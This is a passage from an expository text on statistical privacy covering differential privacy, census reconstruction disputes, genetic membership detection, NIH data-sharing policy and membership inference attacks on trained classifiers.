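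The formal requirement is weaker than a ban on all disclosure in Dalenius's sense. In the theorem, an attacker succeeds only by producing a complete secret. Under Dalenius's definition any gain in accuracy is enough, so the table of County B's beneficiaries disclosed something even without a hint. Dalenius had conceded almost thirty years before the proof that useful statistics could not, in practice, avoid all disclosure. Dwork and Naor showed that even the weaker requirement fails, for every useful release and every method of protection.

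Statistics can also disclose information about people outside the data. Terry Gross loses her privacy whether or not she took part, just as the survey of Swedish residents discloses something about a captain who has retired to Spain. Dalenius treated this as one more case covered by his definition. Dwork took it as a reason to ask how much a person's participation adds to what a reader can learn about them, instead of how much the reader can learn overall.

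### Differential privacy

Frank McSherry and Dwork devised the replacement, differential privacy. Take two databases, *A* and *B*, that are identical except that one contains an additional person's record. A release procedure *M*, which must involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*A*) is in *O*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*B*) is in *O*].

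The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, removing a person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.72. At ε = 0, no record could change the probability of any result, so the release would be useless.

Dwork illustrates what differential privacy offers a participant with the example of an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. The insurer may refuse her because of what the statistics show. But her chance of being refused is almost the same whether or not the database includes her record, so she has little to gain by staying out or lying about her data.

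A common way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise to the true answer. The designer works out the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record could change the answer. For a count, this is 1. The system draws noise from a distribution whose probability falls by a factor of *e* over a distance equal to the sensitivity divided by ε, which is also the average size of the error. Adding a person to the database shifts the distribution of possible answers by at most the sensitivity, so it changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>.

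The general tracker used four permitted counts to single out one woman. Her record affects three of them, and nobody's record affects more, so the sensitivity of the four counts together is 3. With ε = 1, the average error in each count is three people, which matters little in a count of 50. A questioner who adds two of the counts and subtracts the other two gets 1 plus four separate errors, whose sum has a standard deviation of about 8.5, so he can no longer tell whether his description fits one person or nobody.

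Some large tables need very little noise. If a table sorts people into a thousand categories that do not overlap, each person affects only one cell, so at ε = 1 the error in each cell needs to average only one person, however many cells there are. If the thousand counts overlap, the same person might be included in all of them, and the errors would then need to average a thousand people.

Differential privacy also limits what a reader can learn about whether a person is in the data. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's new odds that she is in the data equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of the release if she is in the data, divided by its probability if she is not. Differential privacy keeps this ratio between *e*<sup>−ε</sup> and *e*<sup>ε</sup>. At ε = 1, a prior belief of 5 percent (odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053) can rise to at most about 12.5 percent (odds of 0.143).

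| Reader's belief before the release | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% to 5.5% | 1.9% to 12.5% | 0.3% to 51% |
| 50% | 47.5% to 52.5% | 27% to 73% | 5% to 95% |

In the town where four residents shared the same characteristics, an accurate file could raise the reader's belief from 5 percent to 25 percent, or even 100 percent. With ε = 1, no release could raise it above 12.5 percent, whatever outside information the reader had based the 5 percent on.

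This calculation assumes that the reader cannot infer from her presence who else is in the data. If she belongs to a household of four who would all have answered or all refused, the data contain either all four records or none, and the ratio can reach *e*<sup>4ε</sup>. The reader's belief could then rise from 5 to 74 percent at ε = 1. Dwork noted that the protection must weaken for larger groups, because the purpose of the statistics is to reveal facts about large groups.

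The definition leaves the choice of ε to whoever runs the system, and the table shows how much that choice matters. It also assumes that people can trust whoever holds the original records. Most importantly, it does not prevent the kind of disclosure that led to it. If the system added a tenth of an inch of noise to the average height of Lithuanian women, the attacker would still know Gross's height to within a fraction of an inch. Dwork wrote that a "bad disclosure can still occur", but that the person's own record would not be the cause.

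### Whether population inference violates privacy

Suppose a thousand workers at a factory drank from the same well, so either all of them were poisoned or none were. Researchers test their blood and publish a differentially private count of the poisoned workers, with ε = 1. The count will be close to either 1,000 or 0, and an error of one or two people hardly matters. Anyone who knows that Ada worked there can then tell whether she was poisoned, even if she refused to take part.

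Some researchers have concluded from such cases that differential privacy protects people only if their records are unrelated to one another. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, attribute this view to a 2011 paper by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, among others. Other researchers say the definition does not assume this, even though everyone involved agrees on the mathematical definition.

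Tschantz and colleagues explain this with an example adapted from Kifer and Machanavajjhala. Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so his answer also contains information about her. If both take part, the release reflects her condition twice.

One way to measure how much the survey reveals about Ada is to compare the results a reader would expect if she reported the disease with those he would expect if she did not. This comparison is associative, so it includes everything that tends to accompany Ada's answer, such as Byron's answer. Its result can exceed the limit that ε sets, unless the records are independent or the reader already knows all of them but hers.

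The other way is a causal comparison, which imagines changing only Ada's answer. Byron's answer stays the same, and the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, however similar the family members are. Tschantz and colleagues proved that limiting this effect for every record and every possible population is equivalent to differential privacy.

If an experimenter could change Ada's genes instead of her answer, Byron's genes might change too, and the effect would reach the survey through both answers. At ε = 1, the probability of a result could then change by a factor of up to 7.4 instead of 2.7. Differential privacy therefore limits the effect of Ada's answer, not the effect of her condition. Tschantz and colleagues relate this to McSherry's distinction between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you", of which differential privacy protects the second.

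The causal account explains what differential privacy guarantees, but not whether that guarantee is enough. Ada may not care whether an insurer learned of the poison from her blood sample or from her colleagues' samples. Dalenius's definition treats the two cases alike, and someone who thinks of privacy as control over what others know about her might reasonably agree. But a rule against learning from colleagues' samples would also have kept the workers from finding out about the poisoning.

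A statistical agency has another reason to prefer the causal account, because it usually promises to protect the information people supply. Title 13, for example, protects something close to McSherry's secrets "from you". Someone who refused to take part has supplied no information for the agency to protect.

### Baselines and the 2010 census

If population inference is not a violation, anyone who measures an attack has to subtract the part of its success that comes from population inference. This subtraction was the central issue in a dispute over the US census. Francis and Wagner (2024) argue in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* that the Census Bureau left it out when it tested its own tables.

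For each census block, an area that may contain a few people or several hundred, the Bureau had published counts by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its researchers treated these counts as equations and used a computer to find a set of individual records that fitted them. They then matched the reconstructed records by block, age and sex to lists with names and addresses, which attached a race and an ethnicity to each named person they matched.

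In 2019 John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, reported that 17 percent of the reconstructed records were exact matches if an attacker used publicly available lists. Francis and Wagner object that such a figure is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the attacker guesses about everyone and is right for 17 percent, or that he guesses about only 17 percent and is always right. They also point out that anyone can reconstruct every vote in an election that ended 600 to 500 by writing down 600 votes for one candidate and 500 for the other, without learning how any particular person voted.

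Alabama sued the Bureau over its new protections, and in 2021 Abowd published more detailed results in response. The attack got 38 percent of its predictions right with public lists and 75 percent with perfect lists, which the Bureau simulated using its own confidential data.

In 2022 Francis reached the same 75 percent without reconstructing any records. He assigned everyone in a block the race and ethnicity of its majority, which worked because many blocks are fairly uniform. His method covered 98 percent of people and required only their addresses. It worked equally well on the old tables and on data protected by the Bureau's new method. Francis suspected that the reconstruction had succeeded only with people who belonged to their block's majority, but he could not check this without the confidential records.

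Francis's guess relies on the majority shown in the published tables. It is a disclosure by Dalenius's definition because a reader would guess less accurately without the tables. Francis considers it acceptable because the Bureau intends to publish the make-up of each block, and one resident's record seldom changes the majority. The critics were therefore comparing the release roughly with one that lacked the person's record, as in differential privacy, rather than with no release at all, as in Dalenius's definition.

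Suppose a block has 20 residents, 19 white and one Asian, a woman of 32. Guessing her race from the majority gives the wrong answer. If a table shows that the block's only woman in her early thirties is Asian, a neighbour who knows her age learns her race. Without her record, the neighbour would find no such woman in the table and would guess white, so her own record causes the disclosure.

Abowd and his colleagues accepted the criticism that correct guesses about a block's majority were not privacy violations, and designed a new attack. They reported separately on people outside the majority, and looked for blocks where only one set of records fitted the tables. Among residents of those blocks who were also unique in sex and age group, 95 percent of the predictions were correct. Francis and Wagner estimated that the attack exposed about 908,000 people with public lists, or 0.3 percent of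 the population, and 3.3 million with perfect lists. They regard this as a real weakness but "arguably not a meaningful risk".

Their verdict on the risk is open to question because, although 0.3 percent is a small share, the promise of confidentiality applies to each respondent, and a member of a minority in a small block is the person most likely to need it. Their argument about the first attack is stronger, because nobody could tell leaks from good guesses using the figures the Bureau published for it. That does not show that the old tables were safe, and nobody outside the Bureau could test them.

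Francis and Wagner propose a general method for setting a baseline, which is to measure how well the release allows an analyst to predict facts about people who are not in the data and have no connection with anyone who is. The best such predictions cannot draw on those people's own records, so only success beyond their success rate counts as a leak. A census is meant to contain everybody, so an analyst would have to remove some people and produce the tables again to apply the method.

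The method applies to trained models too. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, from a patient's history and genes. They used it to predict a patient's genetic markers from the dose, and their predictions were 22 percent more accurate than guesses based only on how common each marker was. The same attack did almost as well on patients whose records had not been used in training, and the advantage for training patients was only 3 percent. Nearly all of the apparent leak was therefore population inference. Francis and Wagner dismiss the remaining 3 percent as negligible, but an average could hide a few patients whose records influenced the model much more.

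A baseline must also account for what the attacker already knew. In 2017 Fengli Xu and colleagues reported that they could reconstruct phone users' movements from hourly counts of phones in each area, with 73 to 91 percent accuracy. They assumed the attacker knew where a person lived and worked. Francis and Wagner calculated that someone who spends ten hours at home and eight at work is in one of those places for 75 percent of the day, so the 73 percent figure might reflect no new knowledge.

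### What the Census Bureau plans for 2030

The Bureau protected the 2010 tables mainly by grouping people and swapping records. For 2020 it replaced swapping with differentially private noise, but kept each state's total population exact. Alabama dropped its suit, and states drew their voting districts from the noisy data.

In 2025 the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* set out a similar plan for the next census. A working group had compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping, and chosen noise with a mathematical guarantee to protect the population count of each block. State totals would again be exact.

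The government has since overruled this plan. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order effective 4 June, bars the Bureau from using noise in any statistical product. It makes coarsening (publishing less detail) the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson argued that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, replied that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", and expected most political mapmakers to find the resulting data unusable.

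In August 2026 the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirmed that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 figures stand. The order counts rounding as coarsening, but random rounding, which Statistics Canada adopted in 1971, seems to be noise. Ordinary rounding is still allowed, though it has the weakness that Fellegi and Phillips found, and so is suppression, though it requires hiding extra cells.

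After Bureau leaders answered questions at a statistical conference in Boston on 2 August, Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reported that they were not discontinuing any data products. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which drew on audience members' notes, reported that the Bureau would withdraw entire data sets. Both may be partly right if the Bureau keeps every product but drops some tables. The Bureau has acknowledged that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of what it publishes, especially for small areas and small groups.

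The Bureau had not chosen a method for 2030 as of that August. It plans to publish trial data for comment in mid-2027, and a new administration could revoke the order before the census.

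## Detecting a person's presence from published averages

Two years after Dwork published her proof about Dalenius's standard, a group working on crime-scene DNA found that published averages could reveal who had taken part in a genetic study. In the mid-2000s geneticists had routinely published such averages over hundreds or thousands of volunteers, assuming that nobody could identify the participants from them.

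### From DNA mixtures to genome studies

Forensic scientists often find DNA from several people on the same surface. In 2008 they could not easily tell whether a particular person's DNA was in such a mixture if it made up less than about 10 percent of the total. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, solved this problem by measuring hundreds of thousands of places in the genome instead of a few.

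They used single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. A typical SNP has two variants, A and B. Everyone inherits two copies, so variant A makes up 0, 50 or 100 percent of one person's copies. In a mixture of several people's DNA, it can make up any share, which a laboratory chip can measure approximately.

At each SNP, the test compares the person's share of variant A with its share in the mixture and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

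distance = |person − reference| − |person − mixture|

The distance is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference. Suppose that at one SNP a man has two copies of A (100 percent), and A makes up 50 percent of the reference and 52 percent of the mixture. The distance is 50 − 48, or 2 points. Chance could easily produce that at a single SNP, so Homer and colleagues averaged the distance over all the SNPs and divided the average by its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. The result should be near zero for someone whose DNA is not in the mixture, and positive for someone whose DNA is.

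Homer and colleagues first simulated mixtures of 10 to 1,000 people, drawn from 1,423 volunteers in a British study. Between 10,000 and 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect people who had contributed 0.1 to 10 percent of the DNA. They then prepared eight real mixtures using DNA from HapMap, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified all the HapMap contributors with no false positives. In one of these mixtures, 50,000 SNPs separated contributors from others as well as all 504,605 did.

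In their summary, Homer and colleagues gave the smallest contribution they detected as under 0.1 percent of the DNA in a mixture, but their results gave it as 0.15 to 0.25 percent. In one mixture, 47 people together contributed 5 percent of the DNA, which implies about 0.11 percent each.

The only false positives in the mixtures of two people were relatives of a contributor. Parents and children scored about midway between contributors and strangers. An attacker who has only a mother's DNA data can therefore detect her son.

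The result also mattered for genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease (cases) than in people without it (controls). Many studies published the frequency of every variant in each group, partly to avoid releasing individual records. These frequencies resemble measurements of a DNA mixture, without the laboratory noise. Anyone who had a person's SNP data could test whether that person was among the cases, and so learn that they had the disease.

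In a fact sheet, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2008) reported that it had removed files of summary statistics from the public parts of its databases on 25 August, four days before the article appeared. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew data. Researchers could still apply to NIH for access if they promised to keep the data confidential. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) added that an attacker could use odds ratios, which measure how strongly a variant is associated with a disease, in much the same way as frequencies.

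NIH knew of no misuse, and noted that an attacker would need at least 10,000 of the person's SNPs and would learn only that the person was in a particular group. It still considered the risk enough reason to restrict access. The 1978 committee had not shown the same concern about files on disabled people.

### Why averages give members away

Including a person's value in a group's average moves the average slightly closer to that value. These small effects add up across attributes, as a simple version of the test shows. Suppose an agency publishes the exact share of *n* people who have each of *d* yes/no attributes. Suppose also that the attributes are independent and that the attacker knows how common each one is in the population.

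For one attribute, let *p* be its share in the population and *q* its published share in the group. Let *y* be 1 if the target has the attribute and 0 if not. The attacker calculates

(*y* − *p*) × (*q* − *p*)

and adds up the results for all *d* attributes. The product is positive if the target and the group differ from the population in the same direction.

For someone outside the group, *y* is unrelated to *q*, so the products average zero. For a member, the published share *q* includes her own value divided by *n*. The other members' values are unrelated to hers and cancel out on average, leaving (*y* − *p*)²/*n*. The average of (*y* − *p*)² is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes/no attribute, so a member's total averages *d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

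The attacker has to compare this with the chance variation in an outsider's total. The standard deviation of *y* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), and that of *q*, an average over *n* people, is smaller by a factor of √*n*. Each product therefore has a standard deviation of *p*(1 − *p*)/√*n*, and the sum of *d* independent products has one √*d* times larger. Dividing a member's average total by this standard deviation gives

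[*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] ÷ [√*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/√*n*] = √(*d*/*n*).

Members therefore score about √(*d*/*n*) standard deviations above outsiders. If some attributes are more common than others, the attacker can get the same result by dividing each product by that attribute's *p*(1 − *p*).

When half the population has an attribute, one member of a group of 100 moves the group's published share by only half a percentage point, while chance typically moves it by five. An attacker who knows a person's attributes can combine many of these small effects. For each attribute, the attacker multiplies the person's difference from the population share by the group's difference from it, then adds up the products. With 2,500 independent attributes of this kind, the total averages 6.25 for members and zero for outsiders. The standard deviation is about 1.25, so the averages are five standard deviations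 apart. A cutoff halfway between them wrongly includes about 0.6 percent of outsiders and misses about 0.6 percent of members.

This is accurate enough to check one suspected member, but not to search a whole population. Among a million outsiders, the same threshold would wrongly include about 6,200 people, far more than the 99 or so members it would find. With 10,000 attributes, the separation between members and outsiders is ten standard deviations, and the error rate falls below one in three million.

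Noise increases the number of attributes the attacker needs but does not prevent the attack. Suppose the agency adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or ten percentage points, to each share. The variance of each published share rises fivefold, from 0.0025 to 0.0125, while a member's average total stays the same. The attacker then needs five times as many attributes, or 12,500, to separate members from non-members equally well.

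The same calculation works for other methods and group sizes. This table gives the number of attributes, each held by half the population, that an attacker needs for a separation of five standard deviations:

| What the agency publishes | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shares | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Shares from counts randomly rounded to multiples of five | 2,900 | 25,400 |
| Shares with noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 12,500 | 1,025,000 |

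The random rounding that Statistics Canada used in 1971 hides a single person in a small cell, but it barely hinders an attacker who can add up evidence from thousands of cells. Noise of a fixed size protects people much more in a large group, because each person's effect on the average shrinks as the group grows while the noise stays the same. With such noise, the number of attributes the attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the number of people in the group.

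### How far detection can go

In *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (2009), Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues studied the power of tests that detect a person's presence in a pool, so that they could give researchers guidelines for safely releasing a limited number of SNPs.

For each attribute, the best possible test compares the probability that a random member of the group would have the target's value with the probability that a random member of the population would. If a fraction *q* of the group and *p* of the population have the attribute, the attacker adds log(*q*/*p*) when the target has it and log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) when the target does not. *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization* uses this likelihood ratio as an upper bound on the power of any detection method. When *q* is close to *p*, each term is approximately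 (*y* − *p*)(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *y* is 1 if the target has the attribute and 0 if not, so the simple test is close to the best one.

*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, summarizes a result by Sankararaman's group on exact averages. For a study with *n* participants, an attacker can keep the false positive and false negative rates below any chosen δ if the number of attributes is proportional to *n* × log(1/δ) and the number of reference people the attacker has data on is proportional to *n*. A study that publishes averages for far fewer independent attributes than it has participants reveals little about who took part.

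Bacanu (2017), in *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies is unlikely to threaten subject privacy*, credits Visscher and Hill with a similar finding for groups of uniform ancestry, where power depends roughly on the ratio of independent SNPs to participants. Neighbouring SNPs tend to travel together from parent to child, so half a million of them carry much less information than half a million independent attributes. Suppose they are worth 50,000. If the attacker accepts a 1 percent chance of wrongly including an outsider, the formula gives these results:

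| People in the study | Separation in standard deviations | Members detected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 500,000 | 0.3 | 2% |

The growth of genetic studies has therefore done a good deal to protect their participants. Small studies, including those of rare diseases, remain exposed.

The calculation also assumes that the reference people come from the same population as the study. If they do not, an outsider who shares the participants' ancestry will resemble the group without being in it. In a study of 100 people, using attributes that half the population has, a difference of five percentage points between the two populations on every attribute would raise such an outsider's score as much as membership would. With 10,000 people, a difference of half a point would have the same effect. The attacker would then mistake a difference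 between populations for evidence of membership.

Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tested Homer's method on publicly available data and found it very sensitive to such assumptions. They could not easily decide how high a score should count as a match, and the method wrongly identified more people as present than its theory predicted. Homer and colleagues had drawn their reference group and their mixtures from the same HapMap population, so their perfect results probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with a less closely matched reference group.

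### Noisy averages and one stranger's record

The early genetic attacks used exact averages, and the best of them required a good estimate of the population's frequencies. In 2015 Dwork, Smith and colleagues designed an attack that tolerates large errors in the averages and needs the record of only one other person from the population (*Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*).

The attacker first rescales each published share to run from −1 (nobody has the attribute) to 1 (everybody does). The target's score is the sum of these numbers, with the sign reversed for every attribute the target lacks. The attacker scores the reference person, a stranger, in the same way. If the target's score exceeds the stranger's by more than

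√(8*d* × ln(1/δ)),

the attacker concludes that the target is in the group.

An outsider and the stranger are both drawn at random from the same population, so neither tends to match the published averages better than the other, however the agency altered its figures. The chance of wrongly concluding that an outsider is in the data is at most δ. This guarantee requires only that the attributes are independent and that the published figures do not depend on either person's data.

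With a million attributes and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 10,500. Suppose the population shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent and the agency publishes exact averages. A member of a group of 50 then typically outscores the stranger by about 13,300, so the attack succeeds. Doubling the group size halves this lead. The attacker then needs four times as many attributes, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of attributes while the threshold grows with the square root of that number. For a group of *n* people, the number of attributes required is proportional to *n*² × log(1/δ).

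Noise cannot easily remove the member's lead, because an accurate average has to respond to the data. Suppose the group has 100 people and the agency's errors stay below ten points. The published share must be above 90 percent if everyone has an attribute and below 10 percent if nobody does. Changing the 100 answers one at a time must therefore move the published share by at least 80 points in total, or an average of 0.8 points per person. Without noise, each person would move it by one point.

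An agency that already knew what share of the population had each attribute could publish those shares and ignore its own respondents, and nobody could then detect them. If every population share were either 25 or 75 percent, the agency could instead publish whichever was closer to the share among its respondents, and one person's record would almost never change the result. Dwork and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the population shares vary smoothly over a wide enough range.

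Under these assumptions, the basic attack almost certainly identifies at least one member, but perhaps only one. With more accurate averages and more reference people, it can identify more members. If the typical error in the averages is α, the attacker needs a number of attributes proportional to α²*n*² and slightly more than 1/α² reference people, and can identify a number of members proportional to 1/α².

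An agency can achieve such accuracy by publishing averages for a random subsample of about 1/α² people, for example 100 of its 10,000 respondents. This protects everyone outside the subsample completely. If the agency publishes enough attributes, the bound implies that no method of similar accuracy can expose many fewer people. Methods that treat everyone alike, such as adding noise to the true averages, can expose more. Dwork and colleagues proved that with about *n*² attributes, an attacker can identify nearly every member against such methods.

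Differentially private noise can protect nearly *n*² averages computed from *n* people's data while keeping them useful, so an attack that works against every reasonably accurate method needs roughly *n*² averages or more.

The mathematics of these attacks comes partly from research on piracy. A film distributor can hide a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Customers who compare copies can find the marks that differ and sell a pirated version that mixes them, but they cannot find a mark that is the same in all their copies. A fingerprinting code is a set of patterns that lets the distributor trace the pirated version to at least one of the pirates. In the privacy version, the respondents are the customers, their attributes are the marks and the published averages are the pirated film. If everyone has an attribute, an accurate average must be close to 100 percent, just as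 the pirates must reproduce a mark that all their copies share. In 2014 Bun, Ullman and Vadhan used fingerprinting codes to prove how much noise differential privacy requires. Their attack assumed a particular, somewhat unnatural distribution of population shares, which the attacker had to know very accurately. Dwork and colleagues removed both requirements. Researchers often call this kind of membership inference "tracing", after the "traitor tracing" problem in cryptography.

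Published results other than averages can also reveal a person's presence. Dwork and colleagues cite work by Im and others that had similar success with regression coefficients, which describe how strongly each variant is related to a trait. They also cite an attack by Wang and others that used the correlations between SNPs. It needed relatively few SNPs and could also reconstruct parts of participants' genetic records.

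### What the attacker must already know

Attackers who use these methods need the target's own data, recorded in the same way as the study recorded it, and data on at least one other person from the same population. The intruders whom statisticians and computer scientists imagined in the 1970s and 1980s knew different things and wanted to learn different things:

| Attacker | Already knows | Learns |
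|---|---|---|
| Questioner with a tracker | That the target is in the database, and a description that fits only her | Her salary or another stored value |
| Neighbour who knows who took part | That the target is in the sample, and a few of her characteristics | Her other answers |
| Attacker with published averages | Thousands of the target's attributes, and data on the population | Whether she is in the group |

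The attacker with published averages is trying to find out whether the target is in the data, which the other two attackers already know. He does not need to find the target's record, or even have a file to search.

Few statistical files of the 1970s contained enough information about each person for this attack. The Internal Revenue Service's public file contained 150 items per tax return. If an agency published averages of 150 independent yes/no items for 1,000 people, members would score on average only 0.4 standard deviations above outsiders. Researchers can publish hundreds of thousands of averages from a genetic study of the same size.

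An attacker can use published averages to find out whether someone is in the sample, which Fellegi and Phillips relied on being secret, but only if he already has most of that person's answers. He may then learn something that was not in the data he used for the test. For example, finding a person among the cases in a study of depression shows that the person has been treated for it, which a genome does not usually show.

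### NIH reopens most of its data

How much information an attacker needs became one of the main arguments for reversing the 2008 decision. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Workshop on Sharing Aggregate Genomic Data* (2016), NIH had intended the restriction to be temporary. Workshop participants thought it hindered research, because far more researchers used public data than applied for access to restricted data. The restriction also worked against privacy, because researchers who wanted only the frequencies generally had to request the individual records too, so more people received the more sensitive data.

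Workshop participants considered the risk lower in studies with more people, fewer SNPs, broader populations and less health information. They argued that anyone who had a person's genome could already learn about that person's health from it, so detecting the person in a study would usually be a secondary breach. One participant warned that obtaining and sequencing someone's DNA without permission was likely to become easier.

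In November 2018 NIH again allowed unrestricted access to summary results from most of the studies it supported. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green 2018), a post co-written by the director of the genome institute, said NIH knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research showing it was possible. This is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can work in private on downloaded data and has no reason to report a success. The calculations for large studies are a better argument for safety.

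NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) explain that institutions can keep a study's results restricted if they consider the study sensitive, for example because it covers an isolated population or a stigmatized condition. Results from other studies could become public after 1 May 2019. The exception covers many of the studies in which a person's presence reveals the most, but it depends on each institution's judgement.

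A draft policy from NIH (2025) would require controlled access to individual genomic data but lists summary results as an example of data that researchers typically should not restrict. The comment period ended on 18 March 2026, and NIH (2026) has published the responses.

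## Membership inference against trained models

The genetic studies that NIH debated published long lists of averages. A hospital or company may instead release a trained model, which is also a statistical release. It works more like an online database than a printed table, because a user submits a record and gets back a prediction. Many models are classifiers, which sort records into classes such as types of shopper or kinds of surgery. They usually return a probability for each class, called a confidence value.

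An attacker using a tracker on a 1970s database subtracted one total from another. A classifier returns no totals, so an attacker instead looks for differences in how the model treats different records. Training adjusts a model to fit its training records, so the model often makes fewer mistakes and gives higher confidence values on them than on new records from the same population. A model with a large gap of this kind is overfitted, meaning it fits peculiarities of the training records as well as general patterns.

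### Learning from imitations

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used this difference in the first membership inference attack on such models. Their attacker has a person's complete record, including its correct class, and can submit it to the model, but he cannot see the parameters or the training data. A confidence value of 95 percent tells him little by itself, because he does not know what values the model typically gives to training records and to other records. He finds out by building imitations:

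1. He gathers records similar to those behind the target model.
2. He trains several "shadow models" on them, using the same type of model or the same commercial service as the target. He knows which records went into each one.
3. He submits each shadow model's own training records to it, along with an equal number of records that he left out of its training, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
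4. He trains another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs. He trains a separate one for each class, because typical outputs differ between classes.
5. He submits the person's record to the target model and passes the output to the attack model, which estimates the probability that the record was in the training data.

The similar records in step 1 are what Dalenius would have called extra-objective data. Shokri and colleagues tested how good these records have to be by measuring the attack's precision, the share of records it labels as members that really are members. In an experiment with shopping records, precision was 93.5 percent when the attacker had real records from the same population, and 79.5 percent when the attacker knew only how common each purchase was and made up records to match.

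An attacker can start with only access to the model. He submits a random record, changes some of its details, and keeps a change only if the model's confidence in a chosen class does not fall. Each artificial record took 156 queries on average. The resulting attack had a precision of 89.6 percent, but it found only 53 percent of the members, compared with 99 percent for the attack with real records. It worked badly for classes with few training records, because the search seldom produced convincing examples of them.

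### What the attack found

Shokri and colleagues trained models on records of purchases, hospital stays in Texas, visits to places in Bangkok and answers to the US census, as well as pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The purchase records listed which of 600 products each customer had bought. The researchers sorted the customers into groups with similar habits and trained models to predict a customer's group. The models trained on hospital records predicted the main procedure a patient underwent.

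They trained some models themselves and others through Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, commercial services that turned a customer's data into a model the customer could query. Neither company disclosed what type of model it had built. Half of the records in every test were members, so an attacker who guessed would have had a precision of 50 percent. These are the results for some of the models that Google's service trained:

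| Training data | Right on training records | Right on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census answers, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 20 classes | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

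The attack revealed almost nothing about membership when a model was as accurate on new records as on its training records. Its success generally rose with overfitting and with the number of classes, since a model that has to distinguish more classes must rely on more details of each record. Overfitting did not fully explain the attack's success, however. On the purchase data with 100 classes, the Google model was 34 percentage points more accurate on its training records than on new ones, while two Amazon models had gaps of 47 and 50 points. Yet the attack's median precision was higher against the Google model (94 percent) than against the Amazon models (74 and 84 percent).

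Some of the defences that Shokri and colleagues tried resemble those of the statistical agencies. The attack's precision was 87 percent against a purchase model they had trained themselves. Rounding the confidence values to one decimal place lowered it only to 83 percent. Returning only the most likely class, which is about the least a model can return and remain useful, lowered it to 60 percent.

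Regularization, which penalizes large parameters during training, worked better. A moderate penalty reduced the attack's precision to 73 percent and raised the model's accuracy on new records from 66 to 72 percent. A stronger penalty reduced the precision to 54 percent, little better than guessing, but lowered the model's accuracy on new records to 63 percent. With the hospital data, the penalty that stopped the attack also reduced the model's accuracy from 55 to 35 percent.

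### Setting aside the Dalenius desideratum

Before describing their attack, Shokri and colleagues considered what it would mean for a model to breach privacy, starting with the Dalenius desideratum. In their version, a model should reveal no more about its input than would have been known without applying the model. This is narrower than Dwork's version, which covers anything that anyone could learn about an individual from a release. In Dwork's example, Terry Gross's height leaks even if nobody ever submits her record to a database or model.

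Shokri and colleagues then set the demand aside, citing Dwork and Naor's proof that no useful release can meet it. They also gave a reason specific to machine learning. Suppose a model shows that people with a certain visible trait often have a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone can now infer something about the genes of a person with that trait, even if the model's creator never had that person's record. A good model makes accurate predictions about new people, so its creator cannot prevent such inferences by choosing a different sample or training method.

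"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" (2017) focuses on how much more a model reveals about people in its training data than about others in the same population. Membership inference measures this directly. Someone whose record is not in the data has no membership to reveal, and a pattern that holds for everyone does not help distinguish members from non-members.

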